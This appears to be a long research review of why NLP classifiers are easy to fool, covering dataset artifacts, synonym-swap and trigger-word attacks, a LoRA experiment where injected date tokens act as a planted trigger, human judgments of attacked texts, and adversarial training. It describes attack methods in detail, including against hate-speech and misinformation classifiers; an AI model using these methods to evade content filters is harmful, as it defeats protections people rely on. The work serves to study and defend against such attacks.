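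When Gardner and colleagues kept only 24% of SNLI, far fewer words passed the test, which they take as confirmation that larger datasets are more likely to have artifacts. But a smaller sample has fewer detectable artifacts even if every word predicts the label as well as before, so the result gives no reason to think that a classifier trained on more data is easier to fool. If anything, more data should remove accidental correlations like the one for "stirring".

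### From a biased word to a wrong label

Suppose a linear classifier labels a review positive with a margin of 0.3, and the review contains a word with weight 0.4. An attacker who replaces that word with a synonym of weight 0 lowers the margin to −0.1, which flips the label.

For a neural network, the same argument holds only if the word predicts the label in the training data, the trained network relies on that word, and replacing it changes the network's prediction. Gardner and colleagues measured the first condition and part of the second.

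One experiment tested an ALBERT model trained on SNLI with single-word inputs, leaving the other sentence empty. For each label, it compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The high-z words raised the predicted probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth the size, RoBERTa's probability of entailment rose by only 2.2 points.

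A one-word input is very unnatural, and Gardner and colleagues warn that a model may treat the same word differently in a sentence. They decided against swapping words in real sentences because automatic swaps would have produced mostly nonsense. They therefore argue for the last link but did not measure it.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) describes a search for universal adversarial texts, in this case words placed in front of SNLI hypotheses. The search mostly found words with high pointwise mutual information (PMI) with the wrong label, and "nobody" ranked highest. A second experiment used the words most associated with contradiction, without a search. Placed in front of hypotheses that follow from their premise, "no" reduced accuracy on these examples to 2.3%, "tv" to 1.5% and "naked" to 3.8%.

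Adding "no" may well change what a sentence means, but it's hard to see how adding "tv" at the start could turn an entailment into a contradiction. Word counts alone were enough to find an attack that worked almost every time.

*MINIMAL* (2021) also reports that triggers made from hypotheses alone worked as well as triggers made from both sentences. A hypothesis shouldn't reveal whether it follows from an unseen premise, yet models given only the hypothesis reach 67% accuracy on SNLI, where guessing gives about 33%. Both the models and the attacks evidently exploit patterns in how people wrote the hypotheses.

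These attacks insert words instead of replacing them. The best evidence on replacement is still the synonym rules that Yuan and colleagues derived from word counts, which fooled networks 79% of the time on film reviews. So the last link holds for words that strongly predict a label, but it is unknown whether it holds for words like "for" and "near".

### But "amazing" does mean something

In sentiment analysis, single words are supposed to predict the label, and a classifier that ignored "amazing" would be less accurate. Gardner and colleagues accept this if the goal is to classify real reviews accurately. They apply their standard, that no single word should predict the label, only to tests of whether a machine understands language.

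Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, makes the objection precise with invented three-part reviews, such as "the pizza" + "turned out to be" + "delicious". "Pizza" may predict praise because these reviewers happen to like pizza, while "delicious" predicts it because of what the word means. Changing "pizza" to "sushi" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but changing "delicious" to "greasy" reverses it. Both correlations violate the competency standard equally. To satisfy it, half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones would have to use negation, as in "wasn't disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". No real collection of reviews meets this condition, and nobody would call one biased for failing to meet it.

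Balancing single words across classes does not remove every shortcut. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give the example of a training set of four texts, with "very good" and "not bad" labelled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labelled negative. Each word occurs once in each class, but a model can still memorise the pairs, and will then get "not very good" wrong because it contains "very good". One could go on to balance pairs, then triples, and so on, but once every combination is balanced, a model can learn nothing from the dataset.

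A better approach is to ask how a word affects the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) measures this with two probabilities. A word's necessity is the chance that the correct label changes when a random word that fits the sentence replaces it. Its sufficiency for a given label is the chance that adding it to a text with a different label changes the correct label to the given one. "Titanic" has low necessity and low sufficiency for sentiment, so a good model should ignore it. "Not" is often necessary but seldom sufficient, so a good model has to use it together with its context.

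Synonym attacks mostly fall between these cases. A model has to rely on the word "superb", because replacing it with a random adjective often changes the correct label. It also has to treat "superb" and "terrific" alike, because swapping one for the other doesn't change the label. In naive Bayes, this swap lowers the score by the difference between the two words' weights. If 90% of the occurrences of each word are in positive reviews, the difference is zero and the swap has no effect, although the artifact test would flag both words in a large enough dataset. If the shares are 90% for "superb" and 60% for "terrific", the swap lowers the score by 1.8. Attackers benefit when words with the same meaning are distributed differently over the labels, and "toilet" and "bathroom" are an extreme case. Balancing every word against the labels would remove these differences, but so would giving synonyms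 the same distribution, which is a much weaker requirement.

### Predicting vulnerability from the dataset

The artifact test examines one word at a time. *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data* (Dang, Le and Le, 2024) instead looks for properties of a whole training set that predict how easy the resulting classifier is to fool.

They used nine public corpora: AG News, DBpedia, Yahoo! Answers, two sets of Amazon reviews, two sets of Yelp reviews, Banking77 (questions from bank customers) and a collection of tweets labelled by emoji. They repeated the following steps to produce 500 cases:

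1. Pick a corpus at random and draw 900 training texts from it.
2. Calculate 13 features of those texts.
3. Fine-tune a transformer on them.
4. Attack it with TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack (which uses BERT to suggest replacements) and DeepWordBug, and average the four success rates.

They then trained simple statistical models to predict the average success rate from the 13 features.

| Group | Features |
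|---|---|
| Position of the texts in an embedding space | Mean distance between classes, Fisher's discriminant ratio, Calinski-Harabasz index, Davies-Bouldin index, number of clusters |
| Labels | Number of classes, skewness, kurtosis (how peaked the distribution is) |
| Difficulty | Error rate of a small character-level convolutional network |
| Tokens | Average, minimum and maximum text length, number of unique tokens |

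The embeddings come from a ready-made model that turns a whole text into 512 numbers, so all the features can be computed without training the classifier under attack. For one classifier, the prediction took 153 seconds, while fine-tuning and attacking the classifier took 4,808 seconds.

The results below are R² values, the share of the variation in success rates that the predictions account for. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. "Within" means the predictor was tested on new samples from the corpora it was trained on. "Outside" means it was trained on five corpora, validated on two, and tested on the remaining two.

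| Predictor | BERT, within | BERT, outside | RoBERTa, within | RoBERTa, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.904 | 0.885 | 0.972 | 0.900 |
| Linear regression | 0.841 | 0.871 | 0.907 | 0.829 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.892 | 0.394 | 0.959 | 0.139 |

The random forest predicts well. Outside the training corpora, it also scored 0.864 for ELECTRA, 0.813 for BART and 0.794 for GPT-2, three other transformers. In another test, Dang and colleagues trained the predictor on three victim models and tested it on a fourth, all chosen from BERT, RoBERTa and compressed versions of both, and R² was between 0.62 and 0.81.

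### Which features matter

Some features of the training data have a clear relationship with the attack success rate. Classifiers were easier to fool when there were more classes and when the classes were better separated. They were harder to fool when the training texts contained more unique tokens, perhaps because the model learns more ways of saying the same thing from varied texts.

The remaining feature, the Calinski-Harabasz index, needs some care. Let S_B be the spread between the centres of the classes and S_W the spread of texts around the centre of their own class. Fisher's ratio is

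F = S_B / S_W,

so it is high when the classes are well separated, and a high value went with more successful attacks. The Calinski-Harabasz index normally rises with separation too, but the appendix to the paper defines it the other way up:

CHI = (S_W / S_B) · (N − K) / (K − 1),

where N is the number of texts and K the number of classes. This explains why a high index went with fewer successful attacks, and on this definition the two measures agree.

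Fisher's ratio (F) and the index (CHI) are not independent evidence, however. For N texts in K classes, F · CHI = (N − K) / (K − 1). With 900 texts, this product is 898 for two classes and 68 for 14. Fisher's ratio and the number of classes therefore determine the index, and a high index may just mean that there are few classes.

It is surprising that better separated classes make a model more vulnerable, since one might expect them to leave wide margins. One possible reason is that a few strong words are enough to tell such classes apart, so training never pushes the model to use the rest of the text. But Dang and colleagues attribute the effect of the number of classes to overlap, saying that more classes overlap more and that this makes a model *less* robust. The two explanations conflict. The number of classes may matter simply because an attacker has 13 wrong labels to aim for with 14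 classes, but only one with two.

### Five hundred samples, nine corpora

The 500 cases come from only nine corpora, about 55 per corpus, so they are less informative than 500 independent cases would be. Two random samples of 900 stories from the same news corpus will have nearly the same average length, vocabulary and class separation, and will probably produce about equally vulnerable classifiers. Dang and colleagues also used the same test texts for every sample from a corpus.

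A predictor could therefore do well just by recognising the corpus. For BERT, the random forest's typical error was 5.5 percentage points, which together with an R² of 0.904 implies that success rates had a standard deviation of about 18 points. Suppose the samples from any one corpus differ by only 5.5 points. A predictor that identified the corpus and returned its average would then score

1 − (5.5 / 17.8)² ≈ 0.90,

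without any information about *why* some corpora produce weaker classifiers. Text length and vocabulary would make the corpus easy to identify. Dang and colleagues report no such baseline, so we can't tell how much the 13 features add to it.

The test on unseen corpora is meant to rule this out, and the random forest passes it. But two of the corpora are Amazon product reviews and two are Yelp reviews, and in each pair one corpus is labelled with ratings from one to five stars and the other as positive or negative. An unseen corpus may therefore closely resemble one of the five that the predictor learned from.

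A method that predicts well on familiar corpora can predict poorly on new ones. For RoBERTa, gradient boosting scored nearly as high as the random forest on familiar corpora (0.959 against 0.972) but far lower on new ones (0.139 against 0.900). With 13 features and five corpora to learn from, many different rules fit equally well but give different predictions for a new corpus.

Changing the corpus also changes the task. DBpedia has 14 classes and well-edited text, and its task is to identify what kind of thing an article describes. If its classifiers are unusual, any of these properties could be responsible. Dang and colleagues varied the number of classes while keeping the same kind of text for two corpora, by merging the 77 labels of Banking77 and the 22 labels of an emoji corpus into 2, 4, 5, 10 or 14 classes. But they grouped the emojis by their position in a list, so the merged emoji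 classes are arbitrary and the resulting task is unusual.

Finally, every attacked model is a pretrained transformer. When researchers hold the architecture fixed and vary the data, nearly all the variation in vulnerability has to come from the data, however much architecture matters. A high R² shows that the 13 features track this variation well. Comparing how much data and architecture matter would require varying both, for example by adding an LSTM and a logistic regression trained on the same 500 samples.

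### Robust instances

Varying the training texts within one dataset keeps the task constant. In *Characterizing the Impacts of Instances on Robustness*, Zheng, Xi and colleagues (2023) did this by sorting the texts according to how easily an attack disturbs them during training.

After each of T passes through the data, they shifted the embeddings of every training text x_i slightly, in the direction that increased the model's error most. The text's sensitivity is the average of the resulting errors:

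sensitivity(x_i) = (1/T) · Σ_t max over small shifts δ of loss(f_t(x_i + δ), y_i),

where f_t is the model after pass t. They call texts with low sensitivity robust instances and texts with high sensitivity non-robust instances. Swing instances are those for which the error varies a lot from one pass to the next.

They then trained new BERT classifiers on the most robust, most non-robust or most variable half of the data and attacked them with TextFooler. The datasets were SST-2 and QQP, which contains pairs of questions that may or may not mean the same thing. The success rates are calculated from the accuracies.

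| Training texts | SST-2, clean accuracy | SST-2, accuracy under attack | SST-2, success rate | QQP, clean accuracy | QQP, accuracy under attack | QQP, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92.1% | 6.1% | 93% | 90.1% | 20.8% | 77% |
| Non-robust half | 93.1% | 4.7% | 95% | 86.2% | 18.3% | 79% |
| Swing half | 91.6% | 17.2% | 81% | 88.9% | 20.6% | 77% |
| Robust half | 91.1% | 23.9% | 74% | 75.5% | 28.7% | 62% |

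On SST-2, the choice of training texts changes the attack success rate by 21 points but clean accuracy by only two. The architecture, task, source of the texts and number of texts are the same for all three half-size training sets, so this is much stronger evidence than a comparison of corpora. Adding the other half of the data to the robust half made the model easier to fool, so the improvement doesn't come from the amount of data. On QQP, the robust half also made the model harder to fool, but it lowered clean accuracy by almost 15 points.

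It is harder to say what distinguishes the robust texts. Zheng and colleagues describe them as straightforward and easy for people to understand, while most non-robust and swing texts are ambiguous. This seems to conflict with the finding by Dang and colleagues, because a training set of clear-cut examples should have well-separated classes. Both results could still be right if, across corpora, separation goes along with something else, such as the task, that makes classifiers easier to fool.

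Robustness in this sense also depends on the model as well as the text. Zheng and colleagues measured it by training a BERT model and observing its responses, and a different model might have sorted the texts differently. They didn't test whether the half of the texts that protects BERT would also protect an LSTM or a logistic regression.

Their own follow-up shows how closely data and training interact. The model learns the robust instances so quickly that its error on them falls almost to zero before it has learned everything useful from them. Zheng and colleagues therefore kept all the training texts but stopped the error on the robust half from settling below a fixed level b, replacing the usual loss ℓ for those texts with

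|ℓ − b| + b.

On SST-2, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 6.1% to 46.0%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. The new figure is about twice the 23.9% from the robust half alone, and it came from the same data that had produced the original classifier.

### Changing the data directly

The clearest way to show that a property of the data causes a weakness is to add the property and see whether the weakness appears. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted an irrelevant token, such as a date, a country name or an HTML tag, into training texts from only one class. They then fine-tuned five transformers with 22 million to 8 billion weights using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

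One of these models was trained on data in which every text of one class had a single date added. The attacker then put a date into all 25,000 test texts, whatever their class. The table shows how the model labelled them.

| Training data | Labelled class 0 | Labelled class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No token added | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Date added to class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Date added to class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

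Adding a date to a film review doesn't change its sentiment, so reviews altered this way meet the full definition of adversarial texts. Adding the date moved at least 97% of the texts that the unaltered model had put in class 1 to class 0. When the date was paired with class 1 instead, adding it moved texts from class 0 to class 1. The weakness appeared in both small and large models, regardless of where the date was placed in the text.

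The training set-up still made some difference. When one token was inserted per text, models with more added weights relied more on that token. When inserted tokens made up 10% of each text, more added weights generally helped models use other evidence as well.

All five models are transformers, but the weakness does not require a transformer. If a token appears in all 12,500 training texts of one class and in none of the 12,500 in the other, naive Bayes gives it a weight of about 9.4, more than three times the size of the weight of "meeting" in the earlier spam example.

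The opposite experiment is to remove an artifact. *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks* (2024) describes a model trained first on SNLI and then on extra examples in which trigger words such as "nobody" were spread evenly over the three labels. The extra training made the model more resilient to the triggers. However, it was close to adversarial training, so the improvement could count as an effect of either the data or the training method.

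Joshi and colleagues avoided this overlap by subsampling. They added "!!" to a quarter of the examples in a language inference dataset, 90% of them neutral, and then dropped examples until "!!" no longer predicted the label. A measure of how easily "!!" can be detected from the model's internal representations fell from 47.6 to 10.2. When they did the same for word overlap between the two sentences, which is relevant to the label, the measure barely changed (3.5 to 3.6). Balancing can evidently make a model encode an irrelevant feature less strongly, but they didn't attack the models to test whether they had become harder to fool.

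Editing texts by hand is less reliable. Gardner and colleagues examined film reviews that people had minimally rewritten to reverse the sentiment, and found that single words predicted the label as well as they had in the originals, as one would expect if the writers replaced words like "amazing" with words like "dreadful". But in a set of yes-or-no questions, where the edits changed the answer a little less than half the time, nearly all the artifacts disappeared.

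Most natural artifacts are far weaker predictors of the label than the injected dates. Mateos Salles and colleagues varied how many training texts in one class contained an injected date, from none to all, but whenever a date occurred, it predicted the label perfectly. A word with 60% of its occurrences in one class has a naive Bayes weight of 0.4, so an attacker would need more than 20 such words to match one injected date.

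## Does the task itself make classifiers easy to fool?

A task is the rule that gives every possible text its correct label, while a dataset is a finite sample of labelled texts. Sentiment depends on words like "superb" as part of the task itself, but the link between "toilet" and negative reviews is a chance pattern in a dataset.

Nobody could fool a classifier that labeled every possible text correctly, so vulnerability is avoidable in principle for any task with clear-cut labels. But a task may make it easy to learn a classifier that labels ordinary texts correctly but mislabels edited ones.

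### Three ways a task could invite attack

The label may depend on very few words. Suppose k words supply equal shares of a linear classifier's margin, and the attacker can swap each for a neutral word. The attacker must then change all k, perhaps two in a short review and twenty in a football report. But human readers rely on the same two words in the review, so changing them may also change the correct label. Guo and colleagues used GPT-4o to check for this in edited texts that had fooled BERT. GPT-4o's labels stayed consistent for 61% to 66% of the film reviews, depending on the attack, and for 76% to 82% of the news stories.

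A task may also be asymmetric, meaning that harmless additions never change one of the labels. A scam is still a scam with a page of office news underneath, but a newsletter is no longer harmless once it includes a scam link. Hate speech works the same way. A text should be labelled harmful if *any part* of it is harmful, but a classifier that adds up evidence can label it harmless if it contains enough harmless text. Good word attacks and the "love" attack both exploit this. Sentiment and topic are different, because adding enough praise to a bad review makes it a mixed review.

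Finally, the attacker may have a huge number of permitted edits. If eight words in a review have five acceptable synonyms each, the review has 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, possible versions, including the original. Suppose each synonym independently has a 10% chance of changing the classifier's prediction. The attacker's chance of finding at least one that works is then 10% for a word with one synonym, 41% for a word with five, and 88% for a word with twenty.

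These features can have opposite effects. A news story spreads its evidence over many words, which makes its classifier harder to fool, but an attacker can also make many more edits without changing the story's topic, which makes the classifier easier to fool.

### A formal account of chance words

In *Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (2021), Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues explain how a large vocabulary could make a classifier vulnerable. They imagine two classes and a vocabulary in which most words are equally common in both. In a finite sample, some of these words will still appear more often in one class, so naive Bayes will give them a weight.

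If the training texts contain D words in total, half in each class, and a neutral word makes up a share p of each class, its weight is roughly normal with mean 0 and variance

σ² = (4/D) · (1/p − 1).

(The paper uses 1/D instead of 4/D, which is a valid but looser lower bound.) Among V such words, the expected number with a weight above γ in the attacker's favour is

V · [1 − Φ(γ/σ)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take a million words of training text and 10,000 neutral words that each occur about ten times. Then σ is 0.63, and about 570 of them have a weight above 1, enough to make a word look at least 2.7 times as common in the wrong class. With ten times as much text, practically none do.

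They also bound the number of words an attacker needs to insert. If a text has L words, of which a share r are informative with weights of at most η, then with probability 1 − ρ the attacker needs no more than

rLη / [σ · Φ⁻¹(ρ^(1/V))],

rounded up. The denominator is a value that the strongest chance word will probably exceed. If the informative words add up to 8, four insertions are enough in the example above (with ρ = 0.05), compared with twelve after the tenfold increase in data.

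The task therefore largely determines how many chance words there are, while the dataset determines how well a classifier can estimate their weights. Kuleshov and colleagues simply assume that chance words shift a neural network's score in the same way.

Their most interesting experiment uses DNA instead of language. The task is to distinguish protein-coding stretches of mouse DNA from copies with half the letters randomly changed. Three DNA letters code for each building block of a protein, and most blocks have several three-letter codes. Swapping one code for another that produces the same block leaves the protein unchanged, so nobody has to check whether the meaning has survived.

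The attack reduced accuracy from 94.6% to 8.9% for an LSTM, from 90.8% to 8.0% for a convolutional network and from 88.5% to 8.7% for naive Bayes. It changed 9% to 10% of the letters for the two neural networks and only about 5% for naive Bayes. Exact synonyms can evidently fool all three kinds of model.

Chance words are an unlikely explanation for this result, though, because the naive Bayes model had just 256 features, one for each possible run of four letters, and 100,000 training sequences to estimate them from. A better explanation is that real genes use some spellings more than others, which would make spelling a non-robust feature.

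### Can people still read the attacked texts?

Language has few exact synonyms, so researchers have to ask people whether an edited text keeps its label. If people mislabel the same texts as the classifier, the edits or the task may be the cause.

Ebrahimi and colleagues showed crowd workers 600 news stories, half of which they had altered with HotFlip, their character-level attack. The classifier had labelled all the unaltered stories correctly and all the altered ones wrongly. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the unaltered stories and 85.71% on the altered ones.

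A larger study found a much bigger drop. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked 378 adults to label film and business reviews of up to 50 words. Participants labelled 88.78% of the original texts correctly, but only 71.86% of the texts that nine word-replacement attacks had used to fool DistilBERT.

| Where the attack gets its replacement words | Attack | Edited texts that readers labelled correctly |
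|---|---|---|
| A language model's guesses at words that fit the gap | BAE | 55.4% |
| | CLARE | 55.4% |
| | BERT-Attack | 71.1% |
| Words that share basic units of meaning | PSO | 63.5% |
| WordNet | PWWS | 74.8% |
| Embeddings built for finding synonyms | FGA | 84.2% |
| | TextFooler | 85.9% |
| | Kuleshov | 86.8% |
| | IGA | 87.5% |

Five of the nine attacks misled readers in more than a quarter of cases. The four that use synonym embeddings did not mislead them significantly. This difference makes sense, because a language model may well suggest replacing "superb" with "dreadful" in "the acting is superb", since both words fit the sentence equally well.

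The kind of edit probably explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. HotFlip changed about 4% of the characters and could not turn one real word into another, so readers could usually work out the original. The tasks also differ, since a news story contains many other words that reveal its topic.

Text length also matters. In Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues' *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), readers judged that full-length film reviews kept their sentiment after 82% of BAE's successful edits and 93% of TextFooler's. The BAE figure compares with 55.4% correct labels in the study of short texts.

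### When a "success" changes the correct label

If an edit changes a text's correct label, a classifier should change its answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT's prediction switched from positive to negative, and this counted as a successful attack.

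The figures from Dyrmishi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how common this is. Readers also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the edits account for about 17 points of the 28% error rate. Let v be the share of edited texts that keep their label. If the other edits reverse the label, readers' accuracy should be

0.888v + 0.112(1 − v),

and 71.9% accuracy implies that v is 78%. If the other edits instead leave readers guessing, 0.5 replaces 0.112, and v is 56%. So something like a fifth to two-fifths of the successes were probably invalid. For TextFooler the same calculation gives a v of 93% to 96%, and for BAE only 14% to 57%. Published success rates for TextFooler therefore need only a small correction, while those for BAE may be mostly wrong.

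Other researchers have reached much harsher conclusions by requiring that an edit preserve meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked crowd workers to rate single word replacements. They counted an attack as valid only if each replacement would score at least 5 out of 7 for preserving the meaning. If a share q of replacements pass, and an attack changes i words with probability p(i), the share of valid attacks is about

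Σ_i p(i) · qⁱ.

Each word TextFooler changed had a 24% chance of being a valid substitution, so an attack that changes two words is valid about 6% of the time, and one that changes three about 1%. An estimated 96% to 99% of successful attacks by TextFooler and three other methods were invalid.

This formula treats the replacements in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes their estimate generous to the attacks, partly because readers may object more when several words change. But if some texts have mostly good synonyms and others mostly bad ones, the average of qⁱ is higher than the average q raised to the power i, so the estimate would be too harsh on the attacks.

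More importantly, an edit can change the meaning without changing the label. Replacing "funny" with "clever" changes what a review says about a film, but the review is still positive. Conversely, Morris and colleagues mention the task of telling Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. An edit meant to fool a classifier should be judged by whether it preserves the correct label, so the estimate of 93% to 96% for TextFooler is more relevant here than the estimate of 4%.

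In fact checking, the two tests are nearly the same, because a small change of meaning can make a true claim false. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that, in a manual check, only 7% of edited claims kept their meaning, while 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these edits targeted an adversarially trained model, which may have forced the attack to make more drastic changes.

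### People as attackers

Mozes and colleagues also asked whether people could find valid edits themselves. They gave 43 crowd workers 170 film reviews and a RoBERTa classifier with 93.8% accuracy. The workers could replace single words but had to preserve the meaning and grammar. The screen highlighted the words that influenced the classifier most and showed the classifier's confidence after each attempt.

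People flipped the label on 48.8% of the reviews. Their successful, sentiment-preserving attacks took an average of 10.9 queries, not counting those used to highlight words, compared with 515 for TextFooler and about 141,000 for PSO. But independent readers found that only 58% of the flipped reviews had kept their sentiment, so the valid success rate was about 28%. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem with statements that people had edited to fool a lie detector. Readers found these edits less faithful to summaries of the original statements, and the researchers discarded the worst 70.

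A 28% success rate from a handful of attempts is still high for a classifier that mislabels only 6% of ordinary reviews. An attacker can evidently find a weakness without trying millions of versions, although a longer search finds more.

Attackers don't need very rare words either. In *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples*, Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) compared the replacement words in the sentiment-preserving attacks. TextFooler's were typically about 12 times rarer in the training data than the words they replaced, but people's were only 1.8 times rarer. The weights a classifier learns by chance for rare words may help automated attacks, but they can't explain all the successful ones.

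### What human readers show about the task

The human studies show that most texts altered by HotFlip or TextFooler still have a clear label, so the task itself doesn't make errors on them unavoidable. But people have a brain instead of a transformer, and they have also spent years hearing and reading words like "stirring". Their success shows that robust reading is possible, but not which of these differences in architecture and experience makes it possible.

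People's accuracy on these adversarial texts is also weaker evidence of robustness than it looks, because the attacks searched for edits that would fool a classifier. Showing the results to people tests only whether those edits transfer to them. Texts made to fool LSTMs seldom fool BERT, even though attacks aimed directly at BERT usually succeed. A fair comparison would let the attacker try hundreds of edits on the same human reader, who would have to forget each version before seeing the next. None of these studies did anything like this, so nobody knows how well people would resist an attack that searched for edits that fool them.

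Some machines may resist these edits too. *JevAdvBench* (2026) reports that synonym swaps and similar changes barely affect Jev, a recent model that makes decisions from text.

### Topic, sentiment and entailment

If the task matters, the same attack on the same kind of model should succeed more often on some tasks than on others. Hauser and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify AG News articles by topic and Yelp reviews by sentiment, and ran four attacks on each.

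| Attack | Topic, success rate | Sentiment, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| PWWS | 65.0% | 92.2% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.4% | 93.5% |
| BAE | 14.3% | 31.5% |

Sentiment classifiers were easier to attack every time, as we would expect if sentiment labels depend on fewer words. But edits to reviews are also more likely to change the correct label, so part of the gap may come from changed labels rather than fooled classifiers. When Hauser and colleagues required each replacement to be reasonably similar to the original word, PWWS succeeded on 16.4% of the news stories and 33.3% of the reviews. The gap in percentage points shrank, but the attack still succeeded about twice as often on reviews.

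Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds until people agreed on average that the edits preserved the meaning, and added a grammar checker. They attacked BERT on three sentiment datasets and two natural language inference datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Success rate, usual rules | Success rate, strict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Sentiment | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | Sentiment | 93.2% | 5.3% |
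| MR | Sentiment | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI | Inference | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI | Inference | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Inference looks like the easier task to attack under the usual rules. Under the strict rules, that pattern disappears, and the gap in attack success rate between the two inference datasets is larger than the gap between the two tasks' averages. IMDB goes from the lowest success rate to the second highest.

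A likely reason is that the same similarity threshold doesn't protect labels equally well in every task. "A man is playing an instrument" follows from "A man is playing a guitar", but "A man is playing a piano" doesn't. Replacing "instrument" with "piano" would hardly change the topic of a news story. The usual rules may therefore count many correct changes of label as successful attacks on inference. The strict rules, however, also reject many edits that would have preserved the label.

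Kuleshov and colleagues used their own synonym attack to compare three tasks across different models. The success rates below are calculated from the accuracies. The last two columns show how well people labelled samples of 100 texts per task.

| Task | Naive Bayes | LSTM | Word-level convolutional network | People, original texts | People, edited texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 84% | 60% | 35% | 87% | 93% |
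| Sentiment (Yelp) | 49% | 65% | 63% | 93% | 87% |
| Fake news | 44% | 68% | 17% | 64% | 58% |

No task is the easiest to attack for every model. Fake news is the easiest for the LSTM and the hardest for the other two, while spam is by far the easiest for naive Bayes. If the task alone determined vulnerability, the order would be the same for all three models. The attack had looser rules on spam, where it didn't check whether the edited text still read like a normal message, so the spam figures may be too high relative to the others.

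The fake news results also show a limit of using people as the standard. All the models labelled more than 90% of the original articles correctly, while people labelled 64% correctly. The models must have used evidence that people missed or didn't know how to use, perhaps the style of particular websites. When people can barely do a task, their answers are weak evidence of whether an edit has preserved the correct label.

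### Do translation models hold up better?

Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023), in *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, argue that translation models degrade much less under attack than classifiers do. They attacked transformers that translate English into Russian, then compared the original sentences with the edited ones and the original translations with the new ones. They count an attack as successful only if the translations differ more than the sentences do.

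Most attacks changed the translations about as much as they changed the sentences themselves. Scrambling letters was the most effective attack. It lowered the similarity of the translations by 0.20 more than that of the sentences on BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases on a scale from 0 to 1. On BERTScore, which compares meaning through embeddings, there was almost no gap. Burnyshev and colleagues attribute the models' robustness to their architecture, expensive training and enormous datasets. Architecture alone is unlikely to explain it, since BERT is also a transformer.

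Part of the contrast between classification and translation comes from how researchers score the two tasks. If an edit lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.51 to 0.49, a classifier's prediction goes from right to wrong, although its probabilities have hardly changed. A translation that changed as little would count as almost intact. A translation is also supposed to change when the sentence does, whereas the correct label stays the same.

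The threshold can't explain everything, because small edits sometimes change a classifier's output a lot. In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, changing "opposition" to "oBposition" shifted the classifier's prediction for a news story from 75% world news to 94% business. And translation models fail more visibly when the attacker has a yes-or-no goal, such as forcing a chosen word into the translation, which Hsieh and colleagues sometimes managed with a transformer.

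## With the architecture held fixed, can training remove the vulnerability?

Suppose an engineer trains two copies of the same network on the same reviews with different methods, and one copy turns out much harder to fool. Then the architecture doesn't force the other copy to be vulnerable, because both copies share it. If both copies stay easy to fool, we learn much less, because the architecture might be incapable of anything better, some of the permitted edits might change the correct label, or the training might be poor.

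### Training on the worst edit

Adversarial training replaces each training text with the permitted edit that does the most damage, and minimises the average error on those:

min over θ of (1/n) · Σ_i [max over x′ in N(x_i) of loss(f_θ(x′), y_i)].

The inner maximum is the hard part to compute, because a text can have too many possible versions for any training program to try them all. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) let an attacker swap any word in an IMDB review for a similar one, which gave the median review 10³¹ possible versions.

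One shortcut is to shift the embeddings instead of the words. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps in the direction that increases the error and keeps the total shift within a fixed distance. This takes relatively little compute, but the shifted embedding usually doesn't belong to any real word. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, found that training on edited text gave more robustness, while shifting embeddings gave better accuracy on ordinary text.

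The alternative is to search for real edits. Researchers usually do this offline, attacking a finished model once, adding the edited texts to the training data and training again. The new model may have new weaknesses that those texts don't cover. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) also tests an online version, which attacks the current model at every training step. The search keeps a list of partly edited texts and always continues from the most promising one, so it can return to an earlier text when further edits don't help.

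The experiment used BERT trained on IMDB and allowed synonym swaps in up to 10% of the words. A review counts toward accuracy under attack only if BERT still classifies it correctly after both the paper's own search for swaps and TextFooler's.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.4% | 41.2% | 1× |
| Embedding shifts (FreeLB) | 93.9% | 62.5% | 1.8× |
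| Eight random edits per text, offline | 93.8% | 60.9% | 8× |
| Searched edits, offline | 93.7% | 54.3% | 60× |
| Random edits, keeping the worst, online | 94.1% | 68.5% | 249× |
| Searched edits, online | 94.2% | 78.9% | 271× |

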